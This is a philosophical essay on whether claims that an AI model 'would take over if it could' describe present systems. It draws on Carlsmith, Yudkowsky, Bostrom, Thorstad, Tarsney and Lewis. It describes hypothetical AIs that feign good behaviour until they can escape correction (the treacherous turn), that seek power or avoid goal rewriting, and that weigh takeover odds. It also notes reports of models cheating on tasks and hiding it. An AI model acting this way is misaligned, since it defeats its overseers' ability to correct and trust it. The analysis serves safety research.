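# What an AI system would do with power it does not yet have

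## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some people claim of today's AI systems that "this model would take over if it could", and others deny it about as confidently. Taking over here means gaining control of the world, or of enough of it that people no longer decide what happens. The classic benchmark is Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted from his 2014 book by Joe Carlsmith, who writes on the risks of advanced AI. For most purposes, a simpler notion is enough, in which a system has decisive power if it could take control and nobody could stop or reverse it. No AI model has that power today, so the claim is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something false were true.

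People make claims about what an AI system would do with power it does not yet have even when they argue about models already in use. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the good conduct of Anthropic's Claude models as evidence against the gloomier predictions. It answers a rival explanation, that the models behave well because they are too weak to take over, by arguing that the reasoning the models write out is by and large honest. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, presents contrary evidence that models quite commonly cheat on very hard tasks and do not make the cheating clear in their reports. Both posts rest on observed conduct, and neither can include a case of a model with decisive power. It therefore takes an argument to infer what a model would do with such power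 from what models do now, and that argument depends on what the claim means.

### Two conditions inside "could"

A system "could" take over only if its surroundings make a takeover possible and the system is capable of carrying one out.

Philosophers often use a tennis player to illustrate the difference between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained player who stands at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. Away from a court and without a racquet, the same player keeps the general ability but lacks the opportunity to use it. Someone who has never played cannot serve even with a good racquet and court, and better conditions would not help because she would have to learn how.

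The same goes for an AI model. Suppose one runs on a company's server, and an engineer gives it the password to the payroll system. This changes the model's surroundings but not the model itself, which still has exactly the same numbers as a copy on the next machine without the password. Suppose instead that someone wants the model to plan and carry out a year-long campaign, finding helpers, covering its tracks and recovering when a step fails. If it cannot do that, a password won't give it the skill. Its developer has to train it further, which changes the model's numbers. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's terms fit this contrast. Narrow abilities are those that two exact duplicates must share, while wide abilities also depend on the surroundings.

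Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, make a similar distinction for people who inspect AI systems. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system's environment gives it, such as access to the internet. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances, while its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A chatbot saved on a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but no contextual capabilities. When a system gains affordances, as it does with the password, its contextual capabilities grow and its absolute capabilities stay the same.

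They add a category that makes the distinction less clear: reachable capabilities, which include whatever a system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. Their example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could use a web browser to find a calculator. So a system can get some missing skills from its surroundings, but people disagree about whether it could get the skills that a takeover needs this way.

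### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text, cut into pieces called tokens, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Ordinary software uses the scores to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The scores depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts enormous quantities of text well, then adjust them again, with examples and rewards, until it answers questions and follows instructions.

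None of this acts on the world. Turning the model into an agent takes fairly modest engineering. Software scans the model's output for commands, such as a request to search the web or run a program, carries them out and pastes the results back into the text. The model's next output then depends on the results of its last one. After a few hundred rounds, the model may have found a fault in a program, repaired it and tested the repair.

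Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps or copies of itself, and it affects what a system can do a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that has no skill at cyberattacks on its own but shows some, with the same weights, once its prompt includes the manual for an attack program. They therefore take the AI system as their unit of analysis, meaning the model together with its prompts, databases and scaffolding, and treat the bare model as a special case.

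"This model" is nearly as imprecise as "could". A server runs a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model with its weights fixed. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and one product name may refer to several over time. A successor is a later and more capable model from the same developer, which may start from the old weights or from scratch. The training recipe is the data, objectives, methods and order of steps a developer uses to make a model. Running one recipe twice from different random starting numbers produces two checkpoints with different weights, though they will probably behave alike in most situations. Someone who says that a named model would take over might mean any of these, and often has not decided which.

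### Capability, propensity, opportunity

A locksmith can open her neighbour's front door. This is a capability, something she can do if she tries with the means she has, and she keeps it while she is asleep. Her propensity to let herself in uninvited is how likely she is to do it, given that she can. If the neighbour is away and the locksmith is at the door with her tools, she also has an opportunity, meaning that her surroundings and her capabilities together make the action possible. A passer-by who knows nothing about locks would have no opportunity to pick the lock, even at the same door while the neighbour is away.

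Researchers who test AI use these words in much the same way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the account doesn't require the system to have a will. In practice, testers vary the instructions, add worked examples and sometimes train the model a little more, until its output is aimed at the task. They need to do this because a system can have a capability (competence) without showing it on a given occasion (performance), so it may fail because the test was bad.

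A system can also fail because of its propensities, even when it has the skill a task requires. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that can match staff to tasks perfectly but makes worse assignments because of an age or gender bias. It also describes a skilled communicator that does poorly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. Methods for measuring such tendencies are still new. That paper and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) both place a system on a scale where too much or too little of a trait can hurt performance. Refusal is a familiar example in chatbots. Sharkey and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 usually declined to write harmful material, although users who found the right trick, a "jailbreak", could get it to do so.

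Everyday safety depends on both people's propensity to do harm and their opportunity to do it. Carlsmith observes that societies hold down crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and nobody requires a fellow citizen to be trustworthy with unlimited power. The takeover claim concerns roughly that kind of trustworthiness in a machine. But a propensity concerns things a system is able to do, and present models cannot seize decisive power. Discussing how they would behave if they could therefore requires a concept that also covers behaviour they are not yet capable of.

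### Dispositions

That notion is the disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, which a thing can have without ever showing it. The standard example is fragility. A glass can sit in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking and still be fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) remarks that nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems to be necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Philosophers have found this mysterious and wanted to explain it in simpler terms.

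The best-known explanation, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, is the simple conditional analysis:

> x is disposed to do M in condition S if and only if x would do M were S to occur.

For the glass, M is breaking and S is a blow. S is the triggering condition, the circumstance in which the disposition would show. For the takeover claim, x is a model, M is seizing power and S is a real chance to seize it. The analysis restates a puzzling hidden property as a counterfactual. People know roughly how to check many counterfactuals, by producing S and watching for M.

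On the analysis as David Lewis (1997) stated it in *Finkish Dispositions*, something is disposed at a given time to give a response if it would give that response were it to undergo the stimulus at that time. He argued that this is false because a stimulus can itself add or remove the disposition, though he allowed that it "remains true as a rough and ready generalization". Requiring the stimulus to occur at that time causes no problem for a glass, which can be struck at any moment as it is. But if a model would first have to become more capable, it is not obvious that it could undergo the stimulus at that time.

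A second difficulty, which also applies to the glass, is that "fragile" specifies neither the triggering condition nor the response. It leaves open whether the glass must be struck, twisted or shaken, and whether a clean split counts as breaking. Philosophers therefore spell out the disposition in full ("disposed to break in response to being struck") before analysing it. "Would take over if it could" needs the same treatment but seldom gets it. The opportunity could be to control one company's computers or a government, and success could be nearly certain or a one-in-ten chance. Carlsmith emphasizes the odds, arguing that whether going rogue makes sense for an AI system depends on its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be and how good the alternative is. A model might be disposed to seize power in some of these circumstances but not others, and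 "would take over if it could" does not specify which circumstances are meant.

### A condition that nobody can produce

A car maker can learn how safe a model is by crashing a few of the cars into walls. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, wishes that AI safety worked like this and gives several reasons why it does not, two of which bear directly on "could". The first, which he calls the King Lear problem, is that it is hard to tell how people will behave when they have power over you from how they behave when they do not, as Lear learned from his daughters. The second, the lab mice problem, is that the systems researchers would most like to study do not exist yet, so they study weaker ones, as medical researchers study mice. Karnofsky wrote when models could barely deceive anyone, and the cheating that Redwood Research describes has since closed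 some of the gap between the systems researchers can study and the ones they want to study, but they still cannot study a system that has decisive power.

The King Lear problem is that it is dangerous to observe directly whether a system would seize decisive power. Somebody has to give it a real chance, and if it does seize power there is no second attempt. Developers therefore have to infer conduct in dangerous situations from conduct in safe ones, which Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think this is hopeless by itself, since he can be quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less hopeful. It argues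 that engineers do sometimes get things right on the first try, but with strong predictive theories behind them, and that no such theories exist for AI. Neither side proposes to run the test, and they disagree about how far anything else can substitute for it.

Missing capability is a different obstacle, because it remains even when a developer takes no precautions. A developer who did not care about the risk could give a present model full access to passwords, money and an unguarded network. If the model could not run the campaign that a takeover requires, the triggering condition still would not have occurred. Carlsmith lists this among the limits on testing. A developer might want to know how an AI would behave if it became substantially more intelligent, but cannot find out now even if finding out would be safe. Producing the condition requires making the model more capable, and the developer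 would then be testing a different model from the checkpoint that the question was about.

If every army and government agreed to obey a present chatbot, it would hold a great deal of power with its weights unchanged. But that power would not be decisive in the sense above, because the people obeying could stop. Scaffolding is a more serious candidate for giving a present model decisive power, because it adds abilities without changing the weights.

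### Three readings of the claim

On the present-system view, the claim describes the model as it is now, just as "fragile" describes a glass that has never been dropped. On the no-single-answer view, the claim has no definite truth value until someone specifies how the system gained its power. On the recipe view, the claim is about a training recipe and the models it tends to produce, including more capable successors.

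The choice between these views depends partly on facts. If a model has never tried to take over but has also never had the chance, its record may show little about what it wants. If tools, scaffolding and extra computing power can stand in for missing capabilities, a fixed checkpoint could come to hold decisive power, which would make the present-system view easier to defend. If a model that falsely believes it has power behaves like one that really has it, testers can simulate that power without granting it. It also matters a lot whether gains in capability change a model's goals or reveal goals it already had, since today's checkpoint is a good guide to its successors only if the goals were already there. People have long faced a similar problem in deciding whom to trust with an office the candidates have never held, because they can't test the candidates in that office first.

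## First view: the claim describes the model as it is now

On the present-system view, a model is already disposed to use power in a certain way, just as a glass that nobody has dropped is already fragile. Gaining power would change what the model can do but not what it would choose, because the choice depends on the goals it already has, or on whatever in its weights functions as goals. The claim "It would seize power if it could" is therefore true or false of the present checkpoint, even if nobody ever finds out which.

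People often reason this way about one another. A clerk who would empty the till if the camera broke is dishonest even while it works, and an employer who learned this about him would not wait for it to break before acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky has turned the same idea into a rule for designing AI systems.

### The Omnipotence Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital last revised in 2016, Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. The system passes if it would remain aligned, which roughly means that it would still pursue what its makers intended, or if it would at least fail safely. If their current code would lead to bad outcomes with such knowledge and power, Yudkowsky asks why they wrote a program that in some sense wanted to hurt them and lacked only the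 means to do it. He argues that developers should treat a predicted failure as a bug now, whether or not they expect the system ever to gain that power.

He compares it to a fault in rocket software. Suppose NASA found that its code would crash, and the rocket's engines explode, whenever four planets lined up. The engineers would call this a major bug even if the next such alignment were a century away. Correct code does not blow up the rocket under any arrangement of planets, so a crash in this one case means that the code handles some more general case wrongly. On the present-system view, the important point is that the fault is already in the code before the planets align.

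The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a system need not use unlimited power well, and Yudkowsky grants that perhaps no design could. A system would pass if it noticed that something very odd had happened to its abilities, stopped, and saved itself to disk. He contrasts this with a design in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and pause the system, which works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. A system that pauses itself whenever it acquires an unapproved capability does not depend on a guess about how fast its abilities will grow. He likes lists of approved plans for a similar reason. If a system may choose only among kinds of plan that its users have approved, new kinds stay off limits until users approve them, whereas a list of forbidden plans covers only the ones somebody thought of.

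Yudkowsky does not object to external precautions. If developers have built a system that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world, he is happy for them to put the hardware in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) as well. He just wants them to assume, when designing either the system or the cage, that the other will fail.

One of Yudkowsky's cases supports the present-system view particularly well. A system is searching for a way around its security measures, and its developers are sure that none exists. He counts the search itself as the bug. Almost nothing here is hypothetical, because the system is already using computing power to look for a way to do harm, and its capabilities affect only whether it finds one. Such a model would very clearly fit the description "would take over if it could". Most of the dispute, though, is about models that may not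 be running such a search but might start one if their prospects improved.

This view can be stated without imagining an omnipotent system. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, doubts that there is a single way an arbitrarily capable version of a system would be, so he defines alignment by how the actual system, with its actual capabilities, responds to inputs. A system is "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to misbehave because of problems with its objectives. It is "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will in fact receive leads it to misbehave in this way. Inputs include only what arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as text prompts. Direct tampering with the weights does not count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if some kinds of brain surgery would make him disloyal. Carlsmith says that practical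 alignment is what matters in the end, but he regards it as a red flag if a system would seize power over its makers in some physically possible circumstance.

Full alignment is clearly a property of the present checkpoint. But full alignment and the Omnipotence Test can give different results for the models that the takeover claim is usually about. Suppose a chatbot would not seek power on any input it could receive, but would after another year of training. It is fully aligned on Carlsmith's definition, and he treats preventing the later change as a separate problem. Whether it fails the Omnipotence Test depends on what one imagines happening to it as it becomes omnipotent.

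### The same goal with more to choose from

A companion entry, Arbital's *Context disaster*, explains how a system could behave well while it is weak and disastrously later, without any change in its goals. It challenges the common proposal to watch an AI system while people can still correct it and release it only if it behaves well. Drawing balls at random from a barrel gives statistical guarantees about the next balls from that barrel but not about balls from a different one, although the draws may still be informative if the two barrels are alike. Likewise, an AI system's behavior when it has few options may not guarantee how it will behave when it has many.

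The entry illustrates this with a fable that it calls extremely oversimplified. Programmers want an AI that makes people happy, and they train it to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers that tickling also produces smiles, and the programmers patch that out. Later it works out that heroin would make people extremely "happy" by its own measure. By now it can predict that the programmers would object and rewrite its goals, as they did after the tickling, so it leaves heroin alone and acts as reassuringly as it can. In the end it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular computers that meet its definition of happiness using as few resources as possible. The entry concludes that the "same decision system produced a new problem in the new context," which could also summarize the present-system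 view.

Let V measure how good an outcome is by human values, with zero meaning the AI was never run. Running the AI is beneficial if V is above zero and detrimental if V is below zero. Let U be the utility function the AI uses to rank outcomes. At an early time, the AI picks the plan it expects to score highest on U from the narrow set it can then think of and carry out. At a later time, it picks from a wider set. The programmers and the AI each have beliefs about where the AI's plan will lead. Two kinds of disaster then differ in a single estimate.

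| Who estimates V, and for which plan | "More options, more problems" | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers, early, for the plan picked from the narrow set | above zero | above zero |
| The AI, early, for the same plan | above zero | below zero |
| The AI, later, for the plan picked from the wide set | below zero | below zero |

In the "more options" case, nobody is deceiving anybody, and the early plan is good for people as far as either the programmers or the AI can tell. The problem arises when the wide set becomes available, because it contains plans that score far better on U than pleasing the users did, such as stretching people's mouths with steel fingers or covering galaxies with molecular smiley faces.

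More choice can make things worse, even though the wide set presumably contains better plans for people too. Yudkowsky calls this problem Goodhart's Curse. U is an imperfect stand-in for V, so it overrates some plans and underrates others. Picking the plan with the highest U favours plans that are good, but it also favours plans that U overrates. The worst overrating among ten plans may be mild, but among billions there is probably a plan that U overrates wildly, and that plan gets the highest U. Patches help less than one would hope, because programmers can patch only the errors that show up in the narrow set.

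Between the early and the later time, the available plans and the AI's beliefs change, but U stays the same. So if U ranks a catastrophe highest among the plans in the wide set, it already does so at the early time. The formulas assume that the goal stays fixed as capability grows, and only evidence about real models can show whether it does. If it does, "this system would do something terrible with more options" is a statement about the system today.

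The entry's third class of disaster is "revving into the red", in which more computation sends some part of the system down a strange path. Suppose an AI weighs hypotheses by their simplicity and has no upper limit on how much it can care about an outcome. With more computing power, it starts to consider vastly larger universes, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects come to dominate its decisions. It seemed sane before only because it had not considered those possibilities. Such a system would fail the Omnipotence Test, and the flaw is there from the start. But "it would seize power if it could" describes that flaw poorly, so a system can be dangerous as it is now without the takeover claim being true of it.

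### The treacherous turn

"Treacherous turn" is Nick Bostrom's term, from *Superintelligence*. In a treacherous turn, the AI notices before its programmers do that its preferences differ from theirs, and it expects them to alter it if they find out. So the plan that scores best on U, even in the narrow set, is to do what the programmers want to see until nobody can stop the AI from doing something else. A more detailed version of the formulas splits V by date. The AI expects V to be above zero up to the later time, because it is behaving well, but below zero over the whole future. The programmers see the same good behaviour and expect a good future.

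The treacherous turn is the clearest case for the present-system view, because the AI is already carrying out the harmful plan and its good behaviour is the opening stage. In the "more options" case, the AI does not yet have a harmful plan, only a goal that would favour one. Someone who says that a model would take over if it could might mean either, and the evidence to look for is different. Concealment requires the AI to reason now about the programmers and what they would do, and investigators might find traces of that reasoning. If the AI has a harmful goal but has never had a wide set of options, there are no such traces to find, but it also has no reason to hide the goal. Testers can offer such a system small new options and see whether it takes them. If the AI in the fable drew smiley faces with a marker, its programmers would have an early warning, provided they took it seriously.

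The philosopher John Danaher thought the idea of a treacherous turn had a serious drawback. If good conduct can always be a pretence, he argued, it seems that no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a future betrayal. Yudkowsky replied that this is true of evidence from the short-term results of outward behaviour. If a stranger is due to pay you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead, asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not help, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an altruist. Yudkowsky does allow other kinds of evidence, such as a permanent log of the AI's thought processes that would catch its first intention to hide them. His argument also assumes an AI good enough at strategy to know what its testers hope to see, so it has much less force for a system that cannot yet do this.

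### When an attempt makes sense

Even a system whose goals power would serve may never try to seize it. Carlsmith groups the further conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions concern planning. The system has to be able to compare plans by some criteria, and its behaviour in the case at hand has to come from such planning. A language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The system also has to stick to a plan once it has one, and its search has to include plans for going rogue, Carlsmith's term for gaining or keeping power in ways that nobody intended. As for motivation, it has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to get power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help.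 Carlsmith thinks existing agents already plan, follow through and care about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He is less sure whether they consider going rogue and look far enough ahead.

That leaves incentives, which he thinks people often under-analyse. He compares the system's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option and names four attitudes that determine which it chooses. Satisfaction is how good the system considers the non-rogue option, and ambition is how much it values the power it would end up with. Inhibition is how much it objects to what it would have to do to get that power, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Whether she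 tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears the police.

A simple formula shows how these attitudes trade off. Let p be the chance of success as the system estimates it. Let S be the value it puts on a successful takeover, with the unpleasantness of getting there already subtracted, and F the value it puts on a failed attempt. B is the value it puts on carrying on benignly. A system that weighs outcomes by their probability makes the attempt when

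p·S + (1 − p)·F > B

Carlsmith does not assume that real systems calculate this strictly, but the example depends only on the rough shape of the calculation. If F = 0 and B = 0.9, an ambitious system with S = 1 has a left side equal to p, so it makes the attempt only if its chance of success is above 0.9. For a reluctant system with S = 0.5, the left side is at most 0.5, so the system does not make the attempt even when success is certain.

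If both systems are in the position of a present model, with a chance of success of, say, one in a thousand, the left side is 0.001 for the ambitious system and 0.0005 for the reluctant one. Both values are far below 0.9, so neither system attempts a takeover, and that behavior can't distinguish them. Yet only the ambitious one would take over given a good enough chance. They differ in S, and each system has its S now. Anyone who denies that the takeover claim can be true of a present model has to say what is wrong with this example. The obvious reply is that a real language model may have no settled value of S. That is a substantial reply, but it concerns what is inside particular models and does not show that the claim is the wrong kind of claim to make about a model as it is.

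The same arithmetic shows that "if it could" covers more than the chance of success. Suppose the reluctant system's ordinary prospects get worse, perhaps because its developer plans to replace it with a system that has other goals, and B falls to 0.4. It will now make an attempt if its chance of success is above 0.8. Or suppose the ambitious system minds failure a great deal, so that F is −1 and its threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The system's way of valuing outcomes stays the same in both cases. The first case changes only the outcomes on offer, and the second changes only F, which was already part of that way of valuing them.

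Most of these considerations matter much less when an AI has decisive power. If it could take over very easily, the cost of failure would hardly matter, because p would be close to 1. If it could take over in a great many ways, its inhibitions would matter less too, because it could probably find a route that involves nothing it objects to. The remaining question is whether S is greater than B. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting AI takeover relies heavily on this extreme case, and that in other cases one has to look at the details of the system's options and motives. He also doubts that an AI with many routes to takeover would always find one it doesn't object to. If developers could reliably instil objections to lying, manipulating, hacking and takeover itself, they might block most of the routes.

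### Do only plausible gains matter?

In a comment on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wondered whether developers should worry about such extremes. He had in mind a world with many AI systems, or one system with many interacting parts, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted safety even if one part became omniscient while the others did not. Christiano thought this would be nice to have but ambitious. He was not convinced that it mattered much, because he did not expect massive differences in power to arise unnoticed in normal operation. He anticipated the reply that a design that fails when the gap is large enough may also fail at the actual gap, but he did not find this compelling when one can say fairly precisely how small a gap is small enough.

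Yudkowsky answered with an emphatic yes. He argued that if a system becomes unsafe when one part gets too much smarter than another, its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit the stronger part or shut down. He asked what other mechanism would make the system safe in that case. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had called the case unlikely, not safe.

I think this last observation is right, so Christiano's point is no objection to the present-system view as an account of what the takeover claim means. A building that would collapse in an earthquake larger than any on record has that weakness today, even if its owners reasonably decide not to fix it. Christiano's argument is about which weaknesses are worth fixing. One could agree that the weaknesses exist and still reject Yudkowsky's rule that every one of them is a bug.

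The exchange was about gaps between systems or parts of systems, and the argument comes out differently for a single model that grows more capable. Christiano's point is weaker here in one respect, because an alignment of four planets is a remote possibility, while developers are spending enormous sums to make models more capable. But the likely gains come largely from further training, which changes the weights. Nobody expects the gains that would leave the code exactly as it is, such as sudden omniscience. NASA's program, by contrast, stays the same when the planets line up. Lewis handles awkward cases for dispositions by holding a thing's makeup fixed while imagining the trigger, and it is not obvious how to do that when the trigger includes a change in makeup.

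### Useful power and the disposition to seize it

People who think that a model would take over often argue from instrumental convergence rather than from any fact about the model. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that this argument tends to conflate. The first is that power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he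 also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Like the takeover claim, this example assumes success. The usefulness of money shows that S includes something good, but not whether S is greater than B.

Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever. For any assignment of rewards to states, relatively few ways of shuffling those rewards make that state the best place to be, and at least as many, usually more, favour going somewhere that keeps options open. The theorem gives a precise sense in which "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

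Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers gives someone who mildly enjoys robbing old ladies, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He also thinks counting shuffles proves too much. Suppose the "off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most goals favour going there. So either developers can deal with the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland, or the number of states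 in a model is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

His argument against the inference is good, but his case that language models have decent values is much weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model knows the right answer, which is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally. But the problem is the same as with the five-dollar bills, because a model that knew the right answer and had other plans would say the same thing.

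Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He assumes an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that chooses whatever gives the best probability-weighted result by its own ranking. We know nothing about that ranking except that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it, and almost certain to if the extra range extends in every direction.

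But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then the theory often makes no prediction. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes will choose the first option and rule out the bad one, because it then gets a good outcome for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that likes only one of the ten will choose the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/9. So we can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that would predict the choice, without knowing something about what the agent wants.

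Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can also bring about whatever it would have had otherwise, so its outcome cannot be worse. Tarsney concludes that such power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large. The reluctant system has an S of 0.5 and a B of 0.9. If S measured only what the system could do with absolute power, it could not be below B, because the system could use its power to restore the life it had. Its low S must come from something else, such as the lying and harm that a takeover would involve, or a dislike of ruling as such. Tarsney allows for aversions of this kind, but thinks that someone who knew nothing about an agent's preferences would have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to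 it.

Nobody is quite that ignorant about a model that a company has trained and tested, and Thorstad's point about upbringing applies here, since developers can try to instil the aversions that would keep S low. Still, Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, and Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out such odds. The disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. Under Yudkowsky's test, the people who build a system are supposed to show that it would be safe with any amount of power. But someone who says that a particular model would take over if it could also needs evidence about that model, such as weak inhibitions or signs of concealment, and not just the fact that almost any agent would find more power useful.

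## Second view: the claim has no single answer because gaining power changes the system

Would Julius Caesar have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in command in the Korean War? Quine published a version of this puzzle in 1960 and credited it, "nearly enough", to Nelson Goodman. Lewis (1979) retold it with Korea as the war in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, and thought it "right to say either, though not to say both together". A speaker making a point about Caesar's ruthlessness keeps that trait and gives him the weapons of 1950, while one making a point about his knowledge of war keeps that knowledge, which included catapults.

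On the no-single-answer view, "this model would seize power if it could" is incomplete, because something would have to be different for a present model to have decisive power, and "could" doesn't specify what. One speaker may imagine the model exactly as it is, but with every army obeying it. Another may imagine a version that has learned to run a campaign over several years. The two might behave quite differently. Someone who holds this view can still think the question is worth asking, but they think it needs more detail, just as "Is Leeds far?" can't be answered without knowing where the traveller is starting from.

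### What stays the same in the closest case

Lewis explained counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways everything might have gone. On his account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if some world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but without C. Roughly, one changes as little as possible to make A true and checks whether C is then true. The account leaves open which likenesses matter. Lewis considered this a virtue, because the likenesses that matter vary with the conversation, and some don't matter at all. For example, in the nearest worlds where Caesar commands in the Korean War, he uses catapults if his ignorance of physics matters and atom bombs if it doesn't.

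People also have a standard way of settling the vagueness, which they use unless the conversation pushes them towards another. They keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, make a small change that lets the event happen, and let the laws of nature run from there. Lewis's example is Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button in the last days of his presidency. Kit Fine had objected that on Lewis's account no war would have followed, since a world in which the signal fails in the wire is much more like ours than a ruined one. Lewis replied that this kind of similarity counts for little or nothing. In his version, a small miracle makes a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, Nixon presses the button, and the missiles launch because nothing else interferes with the laws. Stopping the signal would take a second small miracle, which a rough resemblance to our world is not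 enough to justify.

This reading handles some versions of the takeover claim easily. If the power comes from a password, an engineer need only paste the wrong line into a prompt, and the model then does whatever its present weights lead it to do. If the power is a skill, no such small slip will turn billions of weights overnight into those of a master strategist. The more natural story is that a manager makes a different budget decision and the developer trains the model for another year. The model's goals are then whatever that training produces. On Lewis's standard reading, "it would keep its present goals" is a prediction about training, which needs evidence like any other prediction. Assuming the goals stay the same because that would make the imagined world more like ours repeats the reasoning behind Fine's dying signal.

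People also slip from one reading to another without noticing. In a story that Lewis borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis calls this reasoning back-tracking because it revises the past to fit the supposition, and he notes that speakers often mark it with words like "would have to have been". The same shift can happen in arguments about AI. One person says that a model would use decisive power badly, and another answers that a model with decisive power would have to have been trained very differently. The second person is no longer holding the model's training fixed, so the answer does not refute the first claim, and both may be right.

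### When the trigger changes the disposition

Even when speakers agree on exactly what they are imagining, the simple conditional analysis can go wrong. It equates having a disposition with what would happen if the triggering condition occurred. In C. B. Martin's counterexample, a dead wire is attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is live before contact. If the machine runs in reverse, it makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, and the analysis wrongly implies that the wire is dead before contact. *Finkish Dispositions* points out that a sensitive circuit-breaker does much the same thing as the reversed machine.

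In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. He leaves it alone, but has resolved to cast a spell that instantly makes it sturdy if anything ever strikes it. The glass is exactly like the others off the same production line, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too, yet it would not break if struck. *Finkish Dispositions* calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anyone put it to the test. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish, as with the dead wire. *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* explains that the sorcerer has to alter the disposition's causal basis, which is the inner property of the glass that would combine with the blow to break it.

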